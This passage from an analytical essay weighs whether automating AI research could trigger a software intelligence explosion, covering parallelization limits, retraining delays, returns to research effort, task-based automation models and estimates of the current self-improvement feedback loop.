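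*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the same approach to develop a rule on 16 artificial games that no human had individually designed. On four unfamiliar games of the same kind, agents using the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm. The rule transferred much less well to the six human-designed games and control tasks that Gaspard tried. Agents improved on all six, but closed only about 19% to 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. This was a single run on a small budget, so a larger one might do better.

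Changes to a model's design may transfer more easily. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), all 41 changes that an AI agent found for one kind of data worked on the others with less than 1% loss. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes agents that found better ways to train language models on mathematics, but it leaves open whether these would help with conversation or programming. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, moving a reinforcement-learning algorithm from video games to robots normally takes a lot of expert adjustment, which the paper's own algorithm, Dreamer, is meant to avoid.

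The evidence favours Forethought on whether learning methods can transfer at all, but it comes mostly from tasks with quick, clear feedback. Forethought proposes developing methods on some digital tasks, testing them on very different ones and a few real jobs, and repeating this until a method transfers well. This answers part of Reed's objection well, because comparing a few learning methods should take much less real data than teaching an AI every job. The proposal works less well for skills such as choosing a menu or a research direction, where each test of a learning method could take months.

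## Can very many AI researchers usefully work at the same time?

Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that can train one can run many copies at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all AI research might think very inefficiently. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

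Eth and Davidson's rough guess was that a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers would double software efficiency every month or two instead of every six months. That is three to six times faster, a small gain for so many extra researchers.

### Discoveries that depend on other discoveries

Some of the extra researchers would have nothing useful to do until others had finished. Yudkowsky wrote that time, as an economic resource, is the ability for events to happen one after another, and suggested calling it "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before anyone had discovered electricity.

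He also pointed out that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, although it could have with some difficulty. He took this to mean that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

A made-up example shows how far extra researchers can help. Suppose a better model depends on 20 discoveries that must be made one after another. For each discovery, researchers must find which one of ten experiments works, and each experiment takes a week. A single team trying the experiments in turn needs 5.5 weeks per discovery on average, or 110 weeks in total. Ten teams can try all ten experiments at once and finish in 20 weeks.

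To go faster, some teams have to start on the second discovery before anyone knows the result of the first. Together, the teams have to cover every combination, which takes 100 teams for two discoveries at a time and 1,000 for three.

| Teams | Discoveries made at once | Weeks for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 4 |

Going from one team to ten saves 90 weeks, while going from 1,000 to a million saves only three weeks. Better judgement would save more time. If researchers could rule out eight of the ten experiments for each discovery in advance, 1,024 teams could cover ten discoveries at once and finish in two weeks. The example also favours having many teams, because it assumes they can list the later experiments in advance, whereas nobody could have planned experiments on transistors before the discovery of electricity.

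*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a huge project could speed up AI development, makes the same distinction. Extra money helps most when there are several approaches to try at once and results come back quickly, and much less when problems have to be solved in order.

Thinking faster can shorten a sequence of research steps even when adding researchers can't. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in a second takes at most about 100 steps in a row. A 2013 computer processor could carry out about 10^14 steps in a row in a day, though each was very simple. But faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, so by Amdahl's law they would still limit the overall speedup.

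### Why do more scientists help so little?

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team called "the World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and the team chose its moves by majority vote, usually with about 5,000 voters. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and another master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into anything.

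Yudkowsky used the match as evidence that human minds combine poorly. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but its roughly 5,000 members still lost to one player. Many were weak players who could contribute little, and members could only describe their ideas to each other in words. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member, and an AI that had analysed a position could have passed its whole state of mind to a hundred others, each of which would explore a different variation.

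Yudkowsky later added a note saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team couldn't see what he was thinking. Yudkowsky admitted that this substantially weakened the evidence. Since Kasparov could prepare for the team's plans, the match is weak evidence about how well a crowd can think.

He also claimed, more broadly, that science benefits much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. As far as he could tell, the world hadn't changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were far more scientists in the later period. He said he knew most fields only from a distance.

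If he was right, the reason matters a lot for AI. Science may have become harder, so that keeping up the same pace takes more people. Or most important discoveries may depend on earlier ones, which leaves little for extra scientists to do once the best ones are working on the next step. AI researchers would face both problems.

Other possible reasons are specific to people. Yudkowsky mentioned Max Planck's claim that new theories win because their opponents eventually die. He also wondered whether an organisation has room for only a few people who feel their work matters, which might explain why a ten-person startup can seem as innovative as a company of 10,000. People also spend years at school learning what others already know, whereas a copied AI starts with everything the original learned.

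Yudkowsky thought the reasons specific to humans were the most plausible, so he expected AIs to work together much better than scientists do. But he said the sociology of science wasn't really his field. Rising difficulty would also explain the slow progress he perceived just as well.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

The equation for software progress used earlier allows for some wasted effort. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden include a parameter for these diminishing returns to parallel labour in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* But in a standard growth model, each doubling raises the pace by the same proportion, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short.

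Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. He gave the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator might let them run many of the tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

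The article summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which adds what he calls parallelization technology to the usual model. This covers everything that lets researchers divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time and put the results together. The useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the technology for combining them. In symbols,

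E = min(R, P)

Here E is effective research input, R is raw research input and P is the most raw input that current parallelization technology can use. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, another million would not increase E until P rose.

Once AI does the research, what happens depends on how fast P grows. Trammell described three cases:

- If P grows at least as fast as research inputs, the standard model's prediction still holds.
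- If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but it won't keep accelerating.

To see how sensitive the outcome is, suppose that P grows in proportion to A^θ, where A is software quality, and that R and P start out equal. This is a simplification and not Trammell's own formula. On a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, so the condition for an explosion changes from λ > β to

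λ × min(1, θ) > β

The table uses the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues' example, in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

| Growth in P each time software doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 76% | 18 |
| 1.8-fold | 88% | 28 |
| 1.65-fold | 100% | 45 |
| 1.5-fold | 114% | 88 |

Progress still accelerates if coordination improves 1.8-fold with each doubling of software quality, but slows down if it improves only 1.5-fold. The cut-off is 1.65, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β, and that ratio is very uncertain. Nobody has measured how much coordination improves in AI research, let alone precisely enough to distinguish 1.5 from 1.8.

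Trammell didn't estimate it either. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and he doesn't claim that coordination problems will necessarily delay one. But he disputes the usual evidence, because he thinks past research was usually short of researchers and equipment rather than of ways to combine their work. If so, we can learn little from past growth about how fast P can rise. Past growth could still be evidence against an explosion, because his model also predicts no explosion on fixed inputs if software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown.

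### Can AI systems learn to coordinate better?

Replacing human researchers with AI should raise P, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and view of a project, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in P. If the number of AI researchers keeps growing quickly, though, it could eventually exceed even the higher limit.

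Copies that think alike may also waste effort by having the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 equally promising research directions. If 100 researchers each choose one at random, they will cover about 63 of them, though a coordinator could get them to cover all 100. Identical copies with the same information may all choose the same one. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human teams, because AI systems are far easier to change than brains, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

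Developers are already working on coordination. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once. Willison (2026), who writes about programming with AI, describes a simpler method in which a main agent hands parts of a job to subagents. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, usually at most about a million tokens, and often works better with less than 200,000. Subagents let the main agent take on a larger job without reaching its own limit.

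These methods still depend on whether a job can be divided. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of university teaching slides, advises starting only tasks that don't have to wait for others. It also says that work by several agents can cost about 15 times as much as an ordinary chat. Some of that cost comes from using even one agent, but computing power used for coordination isn't available for more researchers or experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, raising P may therefore lower R.

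Yudkowsky's argument about bottlenecks implies that AI systems held back by poor coordination would work on improving it, and they could do much of that by writing software instead of building factories. But Trammell points out that finding better ways to coordinate is itself research, so it has its own sequential steps and its own limit on how many researchers can usefully work on it. His model leaves open how quickly AI systems can raise P, and he says researchers have barely studied the question.

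He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the contest to train a small language model quickly, and the same fixed time to work on it. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. Every group would have to start from the same place, because later improvements are harder to find and this could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of crowding.

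His paper also suggests studying improvements already made in the contest. If each one helps regardless of the others, different teams could probably have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them in order. Either study would be cheap compared with training a leading model. However, full-scale AI research may be harder to divide than the contest, because each experiment takes much longer and costs much more.

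### How much do long training runs slow things down?

Each generation of AI researchers also has to wait for the next one to finish training. A training run adjusts a model in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last. Trammell notes that more computing power lets a company run more experiments side by side, but that finishing each series of steps sooner takes technological advances such as faster chips.

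If every training run takes three months, there can be at most four new generations a year, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could still speed up if each generation were a bigger improvement than the last, since better researchers would get more done in three months. But there may be a limit to how much they can improve capabilities in a single generation.

Companies can also make the runs shorter. When training methods improve, a company can use the gain to train a more capable model, to finish sooner, or both. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in efficiency that makes training three times shorter and leaves a tenfold gain for capability. If the first run takes T months and each run takes k times as long as the one before, the total time can never exceed

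T / (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter than the one before, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each is 25% shorter. Real runs can't shrink to nothing, so the next table sets a minimum run length of one month. It assumes that the first run takes three months and that each run starts as soon as the previous one ends.

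| Length of each run | Generations after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 4 | 8 |
| 10% shorter each time | 4 | 15 |
| 25% shorter each time, down to 1 month | 7 | 19 |
| 25% shorter each time, with no minimum | No limit | No limit |

A company that started with a three-month run and made each later run 10% shorter than the one before would have no more new generations after a year than a company whose runs all took three months. After two years, it would have almost twice as many.

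If training efficiency doubles with every generation, a company that shortens each training run by 25% has only a 1.5-fold gain left for making the model more capable. After a year, though, its seventh model would have about 43 times the starting model's effective training compute, compared with 16 times for the fourth model if runs stayed at three months. That assumes AI researchers can find each doubling before the next run starts, even when they have only a month.

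Davidson estimated how much retraining would delay acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough note. His median guess was that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. With retraining, training time would also have to halve, which would take one more doubling. The pace would therefore double after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer. Retraining matters most for the fastest explosions, because if one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining would raise that to two.

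This estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over research while runs are still long and software progress is already about ten times faster than today. The delays in that case were much larger.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run took 30 days | Months if it took 100 days |
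|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Each time is how long software capability takes to become infinite in the model. This endpoint is only a convenient marker, because real progress would reach some other limit first. The explosion takes two to three and a half times longer with retraining, but it still happens.

Despite the note's title, training in this model adds to what the AI has already learned instead of starting from scratch. The delay could be longer if companies had to start again with every generation. On the other hand, some of the delay in the model comes from giving half of the computing power to training, which leaves less for research. When Davidson halves the training time, he also assumes that companies can divide the work among chips well enough. If they can't, he expects retraining to slow an explosion much more.

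The length of today's training runs is partly a business decision. During an intelligence explosion, a model that took three months to train might be out of date before it was finished, so a company would have good reason to train a less capable model that it could use sooner.

AI systems could also improve between training runs by writing better prompts, building better software around the model, or giving it a short round of extra training. Davidson left these gains out of his estimates, but thought that if they were large, an intelligence explosion could be very fast even without retraining from scratch. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to doubt this. Some improvements to the software around a model take only seconds to test, while better training methods take months. The quick improvements account for a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so they would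 probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

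## Does rising capability remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear?

An AI that gets past one limit could soon run into another that is harder to overcome. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), includes two objections of this kind. The first is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The second is that a single component that improves slowly can hold back a whole system, however fast the others improve. Thorstad considers it implausible that growth would stay fast through the many rounds of improvement an intelligence explosion needs.

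New ideas can become much harder to find, as they have for computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling anyway, because the industry kept hiring. In a software intelligence explosion, better software would supply the extra researchers. So the objection that ideas get harder to find succeeds only if the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

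### How much harder does each improvement get?

Eth and Davidson compare the two in their Forethought article using r, the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. This number plays the same role as the ratio λ/β in the earlier equation for software progress.

In a made-up example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling takes three-quarters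 as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles.

In general, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers do it, so

time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

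| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 9.9 | 53.5 |
| 1 | The same | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.4 | 2.7 |

At r = 0.7, progress fizzles out, but software still becomes 32 times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to a year's improvement in today's leading systems, including gains from hardware. The improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research. At r = 1.5, software would double infinitely many times in just under five months. Real software can't improve without limit, so r would have to fall eventually.

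The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Chan and colleagues' earlier example had an r of about 1.4, so under this formula each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. Their figure was 76% because they assumed that doubling the researchers more than doubled the pace.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI:

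| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition, but its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the list is a very rough comparison of a typical 28% annual improvement in algorithms with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

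Davidson previously estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high. So the chip industry had an r far above 1 even though ideas there became 18 times harder to find. If its research workforce had grown as fast as chip performance, progress would have sped up.

Eth and Davidson then raised the software estimates of r to a best guess of 1 to 4. Better training methods combine with better use of trained models and faster thinking, which might double r, and new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss might double it again. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because some past progress probably depended on growing computing power. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes both a clear fizzle and a fast explosion.

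Eth and Davidson's r already includes much of the effect of AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, because they count a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency. Counting that effect again in a reply to Thorstad would exaggerate the feedback. Greater intelligence gives a further reply to him only if a much smarter researcher can find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would find.

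### What if AI can do only some of the tasks?

The standard equation can't represent such a researcher, because it treats researchers' ability and the number of researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI points out that this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

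Tadepalli divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Better AI then helps in two ways. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. In his model,

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = c × A^η × Z

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. X is the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, and Z is the fixed stock of chips that runs it. The exponent μ sets how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks as AI improves, and η sets how fast the chips' output grows. δ and c are constants.

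As long as AI has plenty of labour for the tasks it can do, L human researchers spend all their time on the rest, and research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a constant-elasticity formula like the one for labour and computing power, except that here σ describes how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so the tasks are complements. The weight on AI labour also grows as AI learns new tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, R can't exceed

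L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ were 0, this would be the limit in Amdahl's law. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. The next table gives research output at that value, as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
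|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff, raises output by about a third. When AI labour is only ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't increase output, because there isn't enough AI labour to use the new abilities. Removing either bottleneck, the share of tasks AI can do or the amount of AI labour, therefore raises output a lot only if the other is removed soon after.

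An explosion with fixed chips and a fixed human staff requires both

λη > β

and

λμ > (1 − σ)β

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI labour becomes abundant while people do the remaining tasks too slowly. These tasks are Thorstad's slow component. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but its labour grows too slowly to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

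### What would researchers have to measure?

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, because AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli shows that, during a period of steady growth, two ratios are enough:

r_E = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

r_C = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

An explosion requires both to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates and finds growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r_E, is 1.07. Each doubling would then take about 96% as long as the one before. Progress would accelerate, but so slowly that the tenth doubling would still take about two-thirds as long as the first.

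The result depends heavily on which evidence is used. Half the weight in the average goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a science test, which alone would give an r_E of 1.36. An estimate that excludes improvements whose benefit depends on scale would give about 0.1. The average is 1.07, but it falls to 0.8 if research input includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, because input measured that way has grown faster.

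To measure capability, researchers would ideally have a full list of AI research tasks, the hours people spend on each, and which ones AI can do. Anthropic has compiled something close, with 378 categories of work, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

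The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. This gives an r_C of about 3.45. Taken at face value, it means that the main limit is how many AI researchers the chips can support, rather than the tasks that people still have to do.

There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The estimate of how research work is spread over longer tasks relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. Fitting the same data from one hour upwards would lower r_C to about 1.4, and so would assuming that σ is 0, which means extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Making both changes would lower it to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

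The remaining tasks may also differ from METR's in more than length. METR can score its tasks automatically, but nobody can automatically score a decision about which line of research to start. An AI could have a very long time horizon on programming tasks and still lack research taste.

The equation for capability also assumes that each percentage improvement in AI removes the same fraction of people's remaining tasks. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something close to this assumption, which implies that AI can eventually automate any task. But the model can't be evidence for the assumption, because it takes it as given. The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed. If automation keeps creating new work for people, as faster coding did with code review, their share of the tasks will shrink more slowly than the model predicts.

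Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations to see how much the uncertain inputs matter, drawing values from ranges in the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In 37% only efficiency was too slow, in 7% only capability was, and in the other 7% both were. He says the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, which seems right, since the result depends on which values he chose to include.

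The simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An AI company could measure that rate by recording every few months how much computing power its best models need for the same piece of research, and how that amount changes when more researchers work on it.

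Rising capability is a good answer to Thorstad's point about slow components when the slow component is a task that AI can learn. Once AI has learned it, however, AI labour may become the limit, and on a fixed stock of chips only better software can increase the supply of that labour. A more capable AI would probably be better at finding such software, but whether it could do so quickly enough depends on r_E.

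The answer is weaker for limits the model leaves out. Tadepalli doesn't include computing power for experiments, so both ratios could be above 1 while researchers wait for results. He also counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency, which may understate what an exceptionally good researcher could do. In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research.

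Tadepalli's model also leaves out the time needed to train each generation. In its equations, progress that keeps accelerating in this way always becomes infinite in a finite time. Forethought's work on the dynamics of intelligence explosions finds that progress can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations rapidly approaches zero.

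### Feedback loops and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI development as a network of causes and effects. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI then finds better algorithms. Past discoveries also make later ones easier or harder to find. If the combined feedback from both effects exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

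Even if the core loop is too weak, either of two other loops could let AI remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. AI that needs less compute to run can do more research with the same chips, and AI that earns money can pay for more chips and data. But a software intelligence explosion can't rely on new chips, and the agents in METR's experiment with a small language model soon ran short of good ideas, which suggests that the loop through more efficient AI is weak for now.

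Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of what it was. Further improvements to the same process cannot bring the total below 50%, so the spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

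A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. AI could then move on to another part of training, where it might start a new spurt or make little progress.

This is close to the pattern of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks" that Yudkowsky expected in 1998. General ability could help because an AI that can work on only one kind of algorithm stops when that algorithm can improve no further, while a more general AI can switch to another problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster. A system might therefore switch many times between such problems and still be unable to design a better model.

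They also point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. The self-improvement loop would then continue inside AI companies, with less effect on the rest of the economy.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation of the core loop's strength, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They multiply three numbers:

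return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The last number is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which comes to about 15% more effort for each point.

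When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If research effort had risen fourfold over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop probably wasn't strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

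They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey that they cite, technical workers estimated gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. Here is how the answer changes with the true increase in research effort over the 16 points:

| Increase in research effort | Increase per point | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
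| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

Even if Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, research effort has probably grown less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 suggests a weight on labour of 0.41, in which case quadrupling labour alone would raise research effort about 1.8-fold.

A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress while companies keep adding people and chips. Each improvement leads to a smaller one, and together they eventually make progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without the loop, where s is the loop's strength. That is about 2.3 times as fast if s is 0.56, and about 1.2 times if s is 0.14. An outside observer could easily mistake the stronger case for the start of an explosion.

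But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last nine points, each of those would have added more than 15%, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which is a reason to expect some change of this kind. Nobody has published measurements good enough to show whether the latest models are above or below the threshold.

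### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is enough to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives a similar answer if AI has increased research effort about 1.4-fold, but a very different one if the increase was fourfold. So much of the disagreement over how weak the loop is could come from different estimates of how much AI currently helps researchers.

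Naam accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive, and expects it to eventually improve itself without human help. But he thinks self-improvement could face diminishing returns, with each round achieving less than the last. A runaway explosion would need accelerating returns, which he doubts will come without a major conceptual breakthrough. In support, he cites OpenAI's internal records, where models often needed human help even with short research tasks.

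Naam expects AI to become superhuman in areas such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a computer can produce unlimited practice problems and check the answers. But today's models still have trouble learning reliably from experience, and he sees no reason why superhuman ability in mathematics should automatically bring good judgement about everything else.

The self-improvement loop should get stronger as AI learns to do the tasks that people still do. By Amdahl's law, most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, so a measurement made before then will show little of it. A loop that is ten times too weak today could be strong enough after a fairly small improvement in what AI can do.

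This reply answers anyone who treats today's strength as permanent, but it doesn't show that the last tasks will be easy to automate, since they are likely to be the ones people have found hardest to turn into training problems. It also doesn't address Naam's point about diminishing returns. Automating the last task makes research as fast as AI labour and experiments allow, but after that, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Naam says that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data would help.

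### Does complexity grow faster than capability?

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but expects friction to prevent runaway improvement. He says recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each model produces bigger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects all three to break down, with more repetition and waste as companies put more agents and computing power into a problem.

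Fairly small losses could be enough to keep progress from accelerating. Suppose each improvement would lead to another one 20% larger if there were no friction. If friction wastes a sixth of every gain, the improvements stay the same size, and if it wastes a quarter, each is 90% as large as the last. Lambert could therefore be right even if AI systems are good at research, as long as the losses are larger than the surplus that would have made progress accelerate.

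Lambert takes his general argument from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that a "complexity brake" makes further progress harder as scientists learn more about intelligence. The passage Lambert quotes also cites a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since. But patents are a poor measure of ideas, because patent laws and companies' patenting habits change. Even if ideas per person have fallen, that would only mean that progress needs more researchers, which an intelligence explosion would supply.

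Lambert's examples from the training of language models are more convincing. AI agents can already lower a model's error on a chosen test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measurements at once. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that prepares a model for use after its main training, is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things.

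If researchers make 10 changes to a model, there are 45 pairs of changes that might interfere with each other. With 20 changes there are 190 pairs, so doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the number of possible conflicts. Training a separate model to test each pair would soon use up the available chips. Human researchers manage because they know from experience which few pairs are likely to cause trouble.

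A more capable AI might remove some of this friction by predicting conflicts between changes better than people do and by simplifying systems that have become too complicated. However, each success lets the AI make more changes, which create more possible conflicts. The friction shrinks only if the AI's ability to rule out conflicts between pairs of changes grows faster than the number of pairs. As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured this, though a company could do so by checking how often changes that help separately still help when combined.

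Better prediction also can't solve Lambert's other problem, deciding what counts as a better model. He notes that many AI abilities, such as writing, have levelled off at roughly the standard of human taste. Research has much more room for improvement, but he still expects models to get stuck because there are too many directions to search and no single goal. An AI could choose its own goal and pursue it very efficiently, yet still produce a model that is no better at research.

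Lambert expects progress over the next few years to look more linear than exponential, but the shape of the curve depends on the measure used. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points to the Epoch index. A straight line on that index could therefore mean that algorithmic efficiency was still growing exponentially, but not that its growth rate was rising.

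## What have measurements inside AI companies shown so far?

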